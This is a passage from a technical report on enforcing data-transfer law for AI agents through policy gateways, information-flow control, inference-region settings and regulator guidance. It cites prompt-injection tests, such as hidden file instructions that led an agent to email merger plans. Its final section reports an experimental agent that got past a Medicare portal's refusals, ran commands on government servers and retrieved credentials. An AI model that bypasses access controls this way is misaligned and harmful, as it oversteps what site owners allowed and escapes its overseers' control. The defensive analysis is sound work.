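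The retailer would do best to combine narrow tools for routine questions, labelled records behind the general query tool and a session rule for messages. This assumes that the agent can reach the data only through the gateway.

### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

An Allow can be correct for the policies the engine received and still not justify the action. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action that needs the approval of two policies. One permits it and the other forbids it, but a faulty component passes only the first to the engine, which correctly returns Allow. This could happen at the retailer if an update loaded the staff-access policy but left out the transfer policy.

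The action can also change after the decision. A later component might fill in a default region, or the tool's owner might publish a new version under the same name. An agent could wait several hours before running an approved query, and the contract clauses could have expired by then.

Wang and colleagues propose a separate check that compares the approval with the action before the action can proceed. The approval has to match the exact action, its target, the policies and their versions, and the circumstances in which the engine made its decision. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the input changes, makes these comparisons fast. They tested the idea in 72 scenarios with two policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. A later review found that an otherwise valid payment request could still be approved with a required field missing. Comparing the two programs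 had not revealed this defect because the researchers' reference program had it too.

A gateway also needs to check that a tool call matches the human approval it relies on. One of AWS's temporal policies limits each approval to one payment but does not check the payment's amount or recipient against the approval. If the retailer copied this pattern for Article 49 derogations, an agent could obtain approval to send one guest's details to a hotel, then use that approval to send the whole customer table to an analytics company. Another AWS example avoids this by permitting a sale only if the stock and number of shares match those in the approval.

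*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) attaches the limits to the agent's credentials. The agent describes what it intends to do. If the system approves the request, it creates a short-lived identity that can perform only the approved action on the specified resource. For the retailer, this could be a database login that can read three columns of the returns table for five minutes. The database would refuse anything else, even if the agent had misdescribed its plan.

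Such a login also covers a case that a hash of the query would miss. The approved query might read from a *view*, a stored selection of columns that other staff can edit. If someone adds customers' addresses to the view after the approval, the query and its hash stay the same, but the result now includes the addresses. A login limited to the three approved columns would still keep them out if the database applies the limit to the underlying table.

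## Systems that track where an agent's data came from

ABAC controls whether a requester may read a record. Transfer law also governs where the record's contents go next, and an agent can pass them on seconds after reading them. A gateway that checks each call separately can miss a restricted transfer, because the call that sends the text doesn't show where the text came from.

### Two permitted calls and an unlawful transfer

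Suppose the analyst at the Dutch retailer's Indian subsidiary asks the agent why customers are returning a particular shoe, and tells it to send the answer to the manufacturer, a supplier in Vietnam. The agent makes two calls:

1. It queries the returns table in Frankfurt. The subsidiary's contract clauses are in force and the privacy team has approved the columns, which include customers' comments, so the policy returns Permit.
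2. It sends a message to the supplier. Analysts may write to suppliers about products, so the policy returns Permit again.

The message says that the heel comes loose and that a teacher in Middelburg fell and broke her wrist. The detail about her wrist is health data about an identifiable person, and the retailer has no legal ground for transferring it to the supplier. Depending on which company sends the message, this is a direct transfer from Europe or an onward transfer from India, and either one needs its own ground.

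A session rule against messages to outside recipients would block this message, but it would also block an order for new stock. It would miss the transfer if the agent saved its summary in a file and a second agent sent that file the next day.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two graphs that a decision on a tool call should combine. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. The gateway's policies mostly cover the authority graph.

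### Labels, mixing and exits

The second graph comes from *information-flow control*, which labels each piece of data with its origin, works out a label for anything derived from that data, and checks the label wherever data can leave the system. Dorothy Denning published the method's mathematical basis in 1976.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. In one of their schemes, a label lists everyone who may read the data. If a text draws on two sources, only readers permitted for both may see it:

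$$R_{\text{mixed}} = R_1 \cap R_2$$

The agent may send the text through a channel only if all the channel's readers, $C$, are on the resulting list ($C \subseteq R_{\text{mixed}}$). For example, if the retailer and its subsidiary may read the returns table, and the retailer and the supplier may read a confidential price quote, a message based on both may go only to the retailer.

Like the subset test in the export-control profile, this test fails if anyone in a chat channel lacks permission, but passes if the software cannot fetch the channel's member list and treats the list as empty.

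A second kind of label records whether an outsider could have written the data. Most research on agents focuses on this kind because of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the agent reads. Transfer law depends mainly on the first kind.

The check has to cover every way data can leave the system. A web search for a customer's name discloses the name to the search company, and everyone with access to a shared folder can read a file saved there. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user and calls to the model as harmless by default, though their design can check those too. A transfer policy has to check both, because the analyst is in India and the model may run in another country.

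### How PCAS represents an agent's history

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents PCAS, which extends ABAC with the history behind each request. PCAS records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow to each event from the events that informed it. The graph can cover several agents, so it would connect the first agent's summary to the second agent's message if the summary passed between them through recorded tools or messages.

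A *reference monitor*, serving as the policy enforcement point, intercepts each action before it runs. It has the policy evaluated against everything that led to the action, directly or indirectly. It then allows the action or refuses it with an explanation that the agent can use to try something else.

PCAS normally links an action to the latest message in the agent's conversation, which depends on the earlier ones. It does not try to determine which records the model used, so it treats the action as depending on everything the agent has read in that conversation.

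Policies are in a language based on Datalog, in which each rule derives new facts from existing ones. These two rules, with the variables renamed, find all the events behind a given event (":-" means "if"):

```
Depends(later, earlier) :- Edge(earlier, later).
Depends(later, earlier) :- Depends(later, middle),
                           Edge(earlier, middle).
```

The second rule refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length. Palumbo and colleagues say Cedar cannot do this. PCAS allows an action only if an Allowed rule matches it and no Denied rule does.

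### What the PCAS tests measured

PCAS's best-known result is a rise in compliance from 48% to 93% on customer-service tasks. Three models each attempted six airline and retail tasks five times, first with the company's policy in the prompt and then with PCAS enforcing it. They passed 43 of 90 trials without PCAS and 84 with it. These are pass rates, so ordinary mistakes lower them too. None of the six failures under PCAS was a policy violation. In some, the agent chose the wrong payment method or left out a passenger.

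The researchers chose the six tasks to provoke violations. A revised version of the paper, which renames the system FORGE, covers all 164 airline and retail tasks in the benchmark. The success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. These figures are a better guide to what a company would gain on everyday work.

Another test is closer to the shoe supplier's problem. An agent read a file with hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a written prohibition, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of three PCAS configurations, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless task every time, which was to email a summary to a colleague inside the company. Because that email was internal, the test doesn't measure how often PCAS would block a lawful message to an outsider.

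In a third test, agents in a drug-safety system had to get approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. They made 42 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without PCAS and none with it. The average run took 102 seconds with PCAS, up from 66 without it, because agents tried the query first and asked for approval after the refusal.

The guarantee covers only flows that PCAS records. An agent that can run its own code might pass data through a file or network connection that the graph omits. The policies also have to be correct. The researchers wrote theirs with a language model's help and reviewed them by hand.

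### A transfer rule over labels

The retailer could add this rule to PCAS:

```
Carries(event, origin) :- Label(event, origin).
Carries(event, origin) :- Depends(event, source),
                          Label(source, origin).

Denied(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "send_message"),
             Recipient(a, company),
             Current(event), Carries(event, origin),
             not Ground(origin, company).
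```

*Label* comes from the data catalogue and *Ground* from the contract register. The rule denies a message if any of the data behind it comes from an origin for which the recipient has no transfer ground. The labels record origins instead of permitted readers because contracts change, and the rule checks the register when the agent sends the message.

For the message about the teacher, the analyst's request is event 1, the result from Frankfurt is event 2 and the agent's draft is event 3. The evaluation goes as follows:

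1. The catalogue labels event 2 "EU customers".
2. An arrow leads from event 2 to event 3, so event 3 depends on event 2 and carries its label.
3. The recipient is the supplier, and the register has no ground for sending it data on EU customers.
4. The action is Denied, even though the rule on messages to suppliers allows it.

Suppose the agent has also read the product catalogue, which both companies may see. The rule gives these results:

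| Message | Origins in the context | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe's specifications, before the query | Products | Supplier | Allow |
| Summary of returns | Products, EU customers | Subsidiary | Allow |
| Summary of returns | Products, EU customers | Supplier | Deny |
| Shoe's specifications, after the query | Products, EU customers | Supplier | **Deny** |

If the catalogue has no label for a tool result, the rule has no origin to test and allows the transfer. The rule's author can prevent this by adding a second rule that gives every unlabelled result the origin "unknown". No company has a ground for that origin, so the first rule then blocks the transfer. Recipients need the same treatment, because the first rule also doesn't apply when the software cannot match an address to a company.

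The analyst's own message is another gap. Costa and colleagues label user messages as public by default, so a customer complaint pasted into the request would carry no restriction. The retailer could label each request according to the systems its sender can access, but this would also restrict many harmless requests.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 use information-flow control mainly against prompt injection. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, a model turns the user's request into a Python-like program, and a restricted interpreter runs it (*ToolFence*, 2026). A customer comment that reads "email me the whole table" cannot add a step to the program. However, the analyst's own request produces a program that queries the returns, summarises them and writes to the supplier. CaMeL can attach sources and permitted readers to each value and check them before a tool call,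 but the retailer would still have to write the transfer rule.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, or have a separate model, which has no tools, read the contents and write a summary into a new variable. The summary inherits the labels of its sources, but the main conversation stays unrestricted.

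They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of injection attacks. With policy checks on, no attack achieved a result that the policies forbade. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when they weren't under attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
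| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, and it did better with OpenAI's o1 than with the other model, which was weaker at reasoning. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably lose less. But the researchers hid data in variables only when an outsider might have written it, so the figures are little help in estimating how much performance an agent would lose to restrictions on who may receive data.

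Later tests confirm that the choice of model matters. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL's success on ordinary tasks varied by more than 25 percentage points between models, though fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded with each model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The two systems completed similar shares of tasks. CaMeL's overhead in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, was 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. The overhead was 29.6 times for FIDES, which sends the full history back to the planning model at every step.

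The systems also guarantee different things:

| System | Guarantee | Main gap for transfer law |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text cannot change the planned steps | The user may have asked for an unlawful transfer |
| FIDES | Labelled data does not flow directly to a forbidden reader | A recipient may learn something from which calls the agent makes |
| PCAS | No recorded action breaks the written rules | Unrecorded flows |

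The gap in FIDES's guarantee would matter if the agent wrote to the supplier's safety department only when a customer had been hurt, because even a message with no customer data would tell the supplier of an injury. *SPA* (2026) closes this gap by making every step inside a condition inherit the label of the data that the condition tests, which restricts more messages.

An auditor can also look for missed flows after the run. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs how data moved through an agent's run, including through decisions and delayed steps. On its developers' own 400 scenarios, it had an F1 score of 0.928 for detecting flows, against 0.522 for FIDES. Because it works from logs, NeuroTaint could find the message to the supplier only after the supplier had received it.

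None of these evaluations measured how well a transfer rule works. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks an agent's events against the GDPR's rules on consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and erasure, but not its rules on transfers.

### When every output inherits every restriction

In the retailer's results, the agent could not send the supplier the shoe's specifications after it had read the returns, even though the specifications contained no customer data. The problem grows with each source. Suppose the analyst asks for a worldwide comparison, and the agent reads four sources in this order:

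| Source added to the context | Who may receive it | Who may receive the agent's output |
|---|---|---|
| Product catalogue | Retailer, subsidiary, supplier | Retailer, subsidiary, supplier |
| Indian customers' returns | Retailer, subsidiary, supplier | Retailer, subsidiary, supplier |
| European customers' returns | Retailer, subsidiary | Retailer, subsidiary |
| Chinese customers' returns | Retailer | **Retailer** |

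The agent can no longer answer the analyst who gave it the task. No later step can widen the list, because each intersection either shrinks it or leaves it the same.

Researchers call this *label creep*. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in a simulator while varying the number of agents, their connections and the tools each one had. Some features of the layout correlated strongly with the loss of usefulness (rank correlation up to 0.96). Depending on its system, a company can therefore reduce label creep by giving each agent fewer tools or connections, but the study found that design alone could not remove it.

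Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels from an agent that used the small model Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Under a transfer policy, a miss could send customer data abroad without a label. Costa and colleagues describe a safer variant, from earlier work by some of them, that identifies the relevant inputs and then has the model write the answer again from those alone. If the estimate is wrong, the new answer may be worse, but it can't quote a record that the model did not receive.

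### Separate contexts, fixed answers and human release

The retailer could use one agent to read returns and another to write to suppliers. In their revised paper, Palumbo and colleagues divide a personal assistant this way into four agents with separate files, and allow queries between them in only four of the twelve possible directions. When the manager's agent asks whether Alex is free this week, the private agent's first answer mentions doctor's appointments. A language model detects this, and the monitor blocks the answer. The private agent then rewrites the answer without access to the original records, so it can only remove details. The second answer gives just the free times.

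The check on the wording can miss a detail, which Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge would be a privacy breach. Separation also leaves open whether the supplier agent can keep sending specifications freely after it receives an answer about returns. That answer comes from European records and keeps their label unless a policy removes it.

A fixed set of answers makes removal easier to justify. FIDES can limit its separate model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list such as "size, colour, fault, delay". It includes this limit in the label, so a policy can release a short choice while blocking free text from the same records. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it.

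A short answer can still be sensitive. Either answer to "Was this customer injured?" is health data if the supplier knows who the customer is. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one customer among a million, so the policy needs to count the answers released. The retailer could limit the questions to groups of customers, for example by asking for the most common reason among at least 100 returns.

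For free text, a person can approve the release. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each approval to the sender, destination, exact content, source versions and policy, and the approval works only once. The system cannot control what the supplier does with the message after delivery.

A reviewer's approval is not a legal ground for a transfer, so the reviewer has to decide either that the text contains no personal data or that the transfer has a legal ground. People who receive many release requests tend to stop reading them carefully, so the retailer should ask a person to release a message only when a fixed answer can't replace it.

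### When a summary stops being personal data

The GDPR applies to a text according to what it reveals, but a label that records only where the text came from treats the following two sentences the same way. "Most returns were due to a loose heel" comes from thousands of personal records and identifies nobody. The sentence about the teacher doesn't name her, but her colleagues would recognise her.

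*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) presents redaction before transfer as a way to meet location rules, because the transferred text is then no longer personal data. This works only if the redaction is thorough enough. The test in the GDPR's preamble is whether someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, including combining the text with other information. The law sets no minimum group size that makes a summary safe. "Three customers in Zeeland reported an allergy" could identify those customers to a supplier that also handles deliveries there, even if most readers could not tell who they are.

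Whether data counts as personal can therefore depend on who receives it. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. That helps an exporter whose recipient has no realistic way to identify anyone, but the exporter has to know what other data the recipient holds. A policy author should make the decision to release a summary specific to a named recipient, rather than remove the label for everyone.

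The decision also applies to only one law. The American bulk-data rule counts records even after anonymisation, so a table of returns without names might fall outside the GDPR but still count towards an American threshold if it covers Americans' health data. A release should therefore remove only the GDPR restriction.

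## Where the model runs, and regulators' guidance on agents

A provenance label records where a text came from, but applying a transfer policy also requires knowing where the text is going. An agent sends most of what it reads to its own model. XACML and similar systems can describe several parties to a request, but companies usually record one location for the requester, and an agent has at least seven locations that could fill that field.

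### An agent's seven locations

The table continues the case of the Dutch retailer and its Indian subsidiary, adding a memory store and a sub-agent (a second agent that takes over part of the task).

| Part of the agent | Transfer it could create | Best source for its location and owner |
|---|---|---|
| User | Disclosure to the user's employer, if that is a separate company abroad | Staff directory; device management for the current country |
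| Company responsible for the agent | Onward transfer, if the subsidiary chose the model's provider itself | Contract register, after a lawyer's assessment |
| Agent software | Disclosure to the company that hosts it | Hosting account |
| Inference endpoint | Disclosure to the model's provider in every round | Provider's contract and current region settings |
| Tool server | Disclosure of the call's arguments, such as a customer's name | Gateway's list of approved tools |
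| Stored memory | Disclosure to the storage company, which may outlast the task | Storage settings |
| Sub-agent | Disclosure of the context to another company and its model | The sub-agent's own entry in the agent register |

None of these values should come from the model, which often doesn't know where it is running. An agent's parts can also be in different places. With Anthropic's hosted agents, for example, a customer can run the tools on its own servers, but Anthropic still stores the agent's long-term memory and copies it to those servers for each session. A retailer that recorded only that its tools run in Frankfurt would leave out where the memory is stored.

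### Reading a record and sending it to the model

Suppose the agent's software runs on the retailer's own servers in Ireland. When it queries the database in Frankfurt, the records stay inside one company, so no transfer occurs. The transfer happens seconds later, when the software sends the records to the American model provider. The database is not involved in that step, so its log will contain only one lawful read from Ireland.

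The retailer therefore needs another enforcement point, a model gateway, between the agent's software and the model. The gateway still misses disclosures that the provider makes from its own servers.

| Step | Database enforcement point | Model gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries the records | Can refuse | Not involved |
| Software sends the context to the model | Not involved | Can refuse |
| Provider moves the request to a data centre in another country | Not involved | Not involved |
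| Provider's web search sends a query to a search company | Not involved | Not involved |
| Provider saves details in the agent's memory | Not involved | Not involved |

For the last three steps, the retailer depends on the provider's terms and settings, which changed several times in 2026.

### Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Microsoft executive Lamanna (2026) describes the boundary as the company's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), and says it goes beyond what regulation requires. Processing outside the boundary is therefore not unlawful in itself, but the customer may need a legal ground for the transfer.

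Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, can use models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude. These are the main changes for customers in the EU and EFTA:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Anthropic becomes a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that Microsoft hires to handle customers' data. Claude runs outside the boundary and is off by default. |
| 25 March | For accounts created after this date, a separate setting turns Claude on by default in some Office apps, still outside the boundary. |
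| 17 April | *Flex routing* begins. At peak times, Copilot's models may run outside the boundary. |
| 5 November | Microsoft announces that Claude in Copilot will run inside the boundary by the end of the year. |
| 9 December | Microsoft is due to turn Claude on for every customer whose administrator has not chosen a setting. |

Microsoft says that when flex routing is on, a model may run in the United States, Canada or Australia. Stored data stays inside the boundary, apart from some pseudonymised data. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* reproduces a notice describing the feature as on by default. Administrators can opt out, and Copilot's models then run only inside the boundary, even at peak times. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) objected that Microsoft had introduced the feature suddenly.

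The December change turns Claude on wherever an administrator has left the setting blank, which previously kept it off. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that Microsoft will respect an explicit refusal. Under the announced dates, Claude could be on by default for up to three weeks while still running outside the boundary. Microsoft may well finish the move before the default changes, but an administrator should check before relying on that.

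Claude will also be on by default for UK customers from the same day, but without the move. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic will process their data in the United States.

Anthropic's most advanced models in Copilot, such as Claude Fable 5, have separate terms. Anthropic stores the data itself, mostly for up to 30 days according to Constantin, and Microsoft's data-protection agreement does not apply. These models stay off unless an administrator turns them on. A contract register with a single entry for "Claude in Copilot" would be wrong for some models, so the policy has to check the model's name as well as the provider's.

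### Amazon Bedrock's cross-region inference

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models, can send a request to a different data centre from the one the customer called. AWS groups its data centres into regions, such as London or Frankfurt, and a customer chooses between two kinds of *inference profile*. A geographic profile keeps requests within one area, such as the EU or the United States (AWS, *Geographic cross-Region inference*). A global profile can send them to any supported commercial region. AWS introduced the global option, which costs about 10% less, for Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025 to handle bursts of traffic (*Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025).

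A profile's name doesn't reliably show where the data goes. *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe*, an AWS post from June 2026, describes the EU profiles as having only EU destinations. But AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns customers with residency requirements not to rely on the geographic prefix in a profile's name. It advises them to query the service for the list of destinations from each region they plan to call, because the list can differ by region.

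*Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a global AWS customer that needed more than a geographic profile offers. It required Claude's processing to take place in London, not just the calls to come from there. The engineers first tried Bedrock's newest endpoint for Claude, but returned to an older interface after running into a limitation. A company's choice of interface can therefore determine whether a residency promise is available.

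### What OpenAI and Anthropic leave out

OpenAI began offering data storage in Europe in February 2025 and added an option to run models there in January 2026, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). By late August 2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed ten regions for storage but only three for running models: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. A company that stores its chats in India therefore has no promise that the model runs there.

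The promise about running models covers only work on GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. Other processing, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF or Word file, may happen anywhere. If an employee of the Dutch retailer uploads a customer's complaint letter, OpenAI may process its full text outside Europe before the model runs in Europe. Connected apps, MCP servers and web search fall under their operators' terms, so if the agent searches the web for a customer's name, OpenAI does not promise that the name will stay in the region.

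Anthropic's own service offers less choice of location. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Data residency* listed two settings for where a model runs, "us" and "global", with "global" as the default. The only region for stored data was the United States. A European company can't use these settings to keep data in Europe, though it can use Claude through another provider, such as Bedrock. The "us" setting is more useful for American export-controlled data, because a drawing could leave the country under "global". But the setting doesn't show the nationality of any provider staff who can see the drawing, which also matters under export-control law.

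Anthropic has a similar US-only setting for companies that use its apps. The setting doesn't cover storage, connectors or other third-party services, according to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*. When Claude works with Slack or Google Drive, for example, those services process the data wherever they operate.

Region settings also don't show where a provider's support staff work. Engineers abroad could view the data remotely, as employees in China did with TikTok users' data.

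### Inference region as an attribute

The retailer can make the model's location an attribute of each request that its model gateway checks. The attribute should list every country where the provider may run the request under the current settings, because the gateway can't know which one the provider will pick. The rule is then:

```
countries = every country where this request may run

Permit the model call only if
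    countries is present and not empty
    and, for each country, the register allows
        this provider to receive this data there
```

Unlike an ordinary XACML match, this rule tests every country. Suppose the retailer's lawyers have approved each provider for the EEA, Switzerland and the United States, but not for Canada or Australia. The rule gives these results:

| Service and setting | Value of the attribute | Result |
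|---|---|---|
| Copilot with a model inside the boundary, flex routing off | EU and EFTA countries | Allow |
| The same, flex routing on | EU and EFTA countries, United States, Canada, Australia | **Refuse** |
| Bedrock, EU profile | The listed EU destinations | Allow |
| Bedrock, global profile | "unspecified" | **Refuse** |
| Anthropic's service, "us" | United States | Allow |
| Anthropic's service, "global" | No list | **Refuse** |

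The value "unspecified" comes from AWS. Many companies limit which regions their staff can use with an organisation-wide policy, and AWS tells them to allow a requested region of "unspecified" if they want global profiles. This is worse than a missing attribute in one respect, because a value is present, so XACML's MustBePresent setting would not raise an error and a rule that forbids a list of countries would let it through. The retailer's rule refuses it because the register has no country of that name.

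"Europe" is also imprecise. Microsoft's boundary covers the EU and EFTA, while OpenAI's European region covers the EEA and Switzerland. Switzerland is in EFTA but outside the EEA, so sending data to a separate company in Switzerland counts as a transfer, although an adequacy decision covers it. AWS's code for London is "eu-west-2", and London has been outside the EU since Brexit. A policy that looked for codes beginning with "eu" would treat the UK as a member state. The policy information point should translate each provider's region codes into countries.

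GeoXACML, an extension of XACML from the Open Geospatial Consortium, represents locations as shapes on a map, so a policy can test whether a point lies inside an area or measure how far apart two places are. It would place the London data centre outside the EU whatever its code, and it suits rules about a laptop near a border or a ship at sea. It adds little for inference, because providers publish regions rather than coordinates, and transfer law depends on countries and companies. Coordinates also don't help if the provider chooses the data centre later.

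### When the provider reroutes under load

With flex routing on, a single request could go like this:

1. The agent's software asks the model gateway to send a context with European customers' records.
2. The gateway looks up the model's location and finds "EU", because somebody recorded where the model usually runs.
3. The policy returns Permit and the gateway releases the context.
4. Demand is high, so the provider runs the model in Australia.

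No component at the retailer has malfunctioned, and the decision point receives no second request when the provider picks a data centre. The same policy would give a lawful result on a quiet day, so a test run then would pass, and the unlawful transfers would appear only at busy times. Listing all the permitted countries prevents these transfers, but the retailer then has to refuse every request while flex routing is on, including those that would have stayed in Europe.

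It is better to limit the provider's choice of region. Anthropic's service accepts a region in each request, and a customer can also set a list of allowed regions so that the service returns an error for any other. The retailer's gateway should set the region in each request, replacing any value the agent's software has put there. The list is still worth setting, because Anthropic lets the creator of an agent session override the region chosen for that agent.

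The reply from Anthropic's service includes a field that reports where the model ran. A gateway can compare this location with the approved region and stop the session if they differ. By then the provider has already received the data, so the field is useful only as audit evidence and for preventing further disclosures.

US-only processing on Anthropic's newer models costs 10% more, and a company that fixes the region can't use spare capacity elsewhere, so it may wait longer or get errors at busy times. Agent software often handles an error by switching to a backup model, perhaps from another provider in another country. The gateway has to check the backup in the same way, or the switch could cause the transfer that the policy was meant to prevent.

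The register also has to be updated when settings or terms change. Anthropic notes that its US-only switch may take effect with some delay, so a gateway should wait for confirmation before relying on the new value. Each entry needs the date someone last checked it. For example, an October 2026 entry for Copilot would record Claude as outside the boundary and off by default, but both details could be out of date by the end of that year.

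### Spain's guidance

Three data-protection authorities published texts on agents in 2026. The most detailed is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page document from Spain's regulator, the AEPD. The AEPD describes it as an introduction to the issues that agents add to a company's data processing, not an analysis of whether a specific use complies with the law.

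Adding an agent will often change the processing itself, so the company has to reassess its compliance, according to Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026). For transfers, the register should therefore tie each approval to the system the lawyers examined. Otherwise a gateway would keep using an approval given before the company added the agent.

Roles also need fresh analysis. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) reports that responsibilities become harder to determine when an agent acts autonomously. That analysis has to be done outside the gateway, which can only use the result.

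The AEPD also recommends practical measures, which Pearl Cohen, a law firm, groups under five headings. A gateway can carry out part of most of them:

| AEPD measure | What a gateway can do | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control of automation, including lists of approved services | Refuse any tool or model that is not on the list; hold some calls for approval | Decide which services belong there and provide reviewers |
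| Data minimisation, including filtering and pseudonymisation | Remove or replace chosen fields before the model call | Decide which fields the task needs |
| Control of memory | Keep one task's stored data out of another | Set retention periods and check that providers delete their copies |
| Continuous assessment based on evidence | Supply logs for review | Design the tests and act on the results |
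| Governance | Little | Give the data protection officer real authority and plan for failures |

The list of approved services is the measure closest to transfer law. It helps with transfers only if each entry identifies the company, the model and the countries where the model may run. If an entry said only "Copilot", the service would remain approved however Microsoft changed its terms.

The guidance includes a "Rule of 2". In October 2025, Meta had proposed a security rule with nearly the same name to address prompt injection. Under Meta's rule, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of these three abilities in one session: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The retailer's agent has all three if it reads customers' comments along with their records and then writes to the shoe's manufacturer.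 A gateway that tracks the session could enforce Meta's rule by blocking that message.

The rule would not determine whether a transfer is lawful. An agent that reads only order numbers and dates, and reports to the analyst in India, could stay within the limit but would still transfer data to two companies abroad in every run.

### Britain's and France's texts

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* on 8 January 2026. The ICO calls its views on data protection "early thoughts" and sets out four scenarios for the next two to five years. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the report states that it is not guidance. It therefore creates no new test for a gateway to pass, and British companies must still apply the existing transfer rules to their agents.

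The ICO published separate guidance on those rules the same month. WiredGov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* describes it as an attempt at a more proportionate, risk-based regime. For a British company that uses Copilot, the administrator's setting for Claude is the more urgent control, because Microsoft's software sends requests for Claude to Anthropic without passing them through any gateway the company runs.

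France's data-protection authority, CNIL, and the country's council on AI and digital affairs published an exploratory note on 20 July (CNIL, 2026). One chapter covers how opaque decision flows in agentic AI blur who is responsible and affect data security. Another is about how to keep the GDPR's principles effective when agents can act. Norton Rose Fulbright's *La CNIL et le Conseil de l’IA et du numérique* links these concerns to agents' growing autonomy and to networks of agents that work together.

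A gateway's log can reduce that opacity if it records who started each task, which agent passed it to which, and where each model could run. But the log doesn't show what happens after a task reaches another company's agent. If the retailer's agent sends a question to a supplier's agent, only the supplier knows which model reads it next, so the contract has to require the supplier to disclose the model and get approval before changing it.

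CNIL followed the note with an article on 5 August. TrustArc (2026) classifies it as non-binding and summarises it as an introduction to agents with measures for complying with the GDPR. It describes an agent as including memory systems and external services as well as models. A company that bases its agent register on this description would have to record the locations of the model, the memory and the connected services.

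## The OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent researching a question got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agent did not access any patient's records, so this was probably not a transfer of personal data. The incident still matters for transfer policy because the agent left the route the website's owner had provided, and a policy works only on routes that pass through an enforcement point.

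### The task and the files

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and admits that its models exceeded their authority on Australian government websites. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces most of the statement. OpenAI had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

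Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes aggregate figures. The portal refused some requests, and the agent got around the refusals. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model could, without an account or password, make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface.

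OpenAI's statement covers four organisations:

| Organisation | What the agents did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands on the portal's server | Internal files, credentials, aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Sent requests through a public crime map, which supplies credentials to visitors' browsers | Configuration, job logs, website metadata |
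| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key | Reporting configuration, aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Used third-party download services; failed to bypass access controls | Statistics that appear to have been public |

OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of the Medicare files. It told Services Australia by email on 10 September that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. If the agency relied on the email, it may have had no reason to replace the credentials.

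The files probably left Australia, since OpenAI is an American company and an agent's tool results go back to its model. But neither OpenAI nor the ministers appear to have said where the model ran or which tools it had. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing old training and evaluation runs, so its records of those runs may contain more copies of the files.

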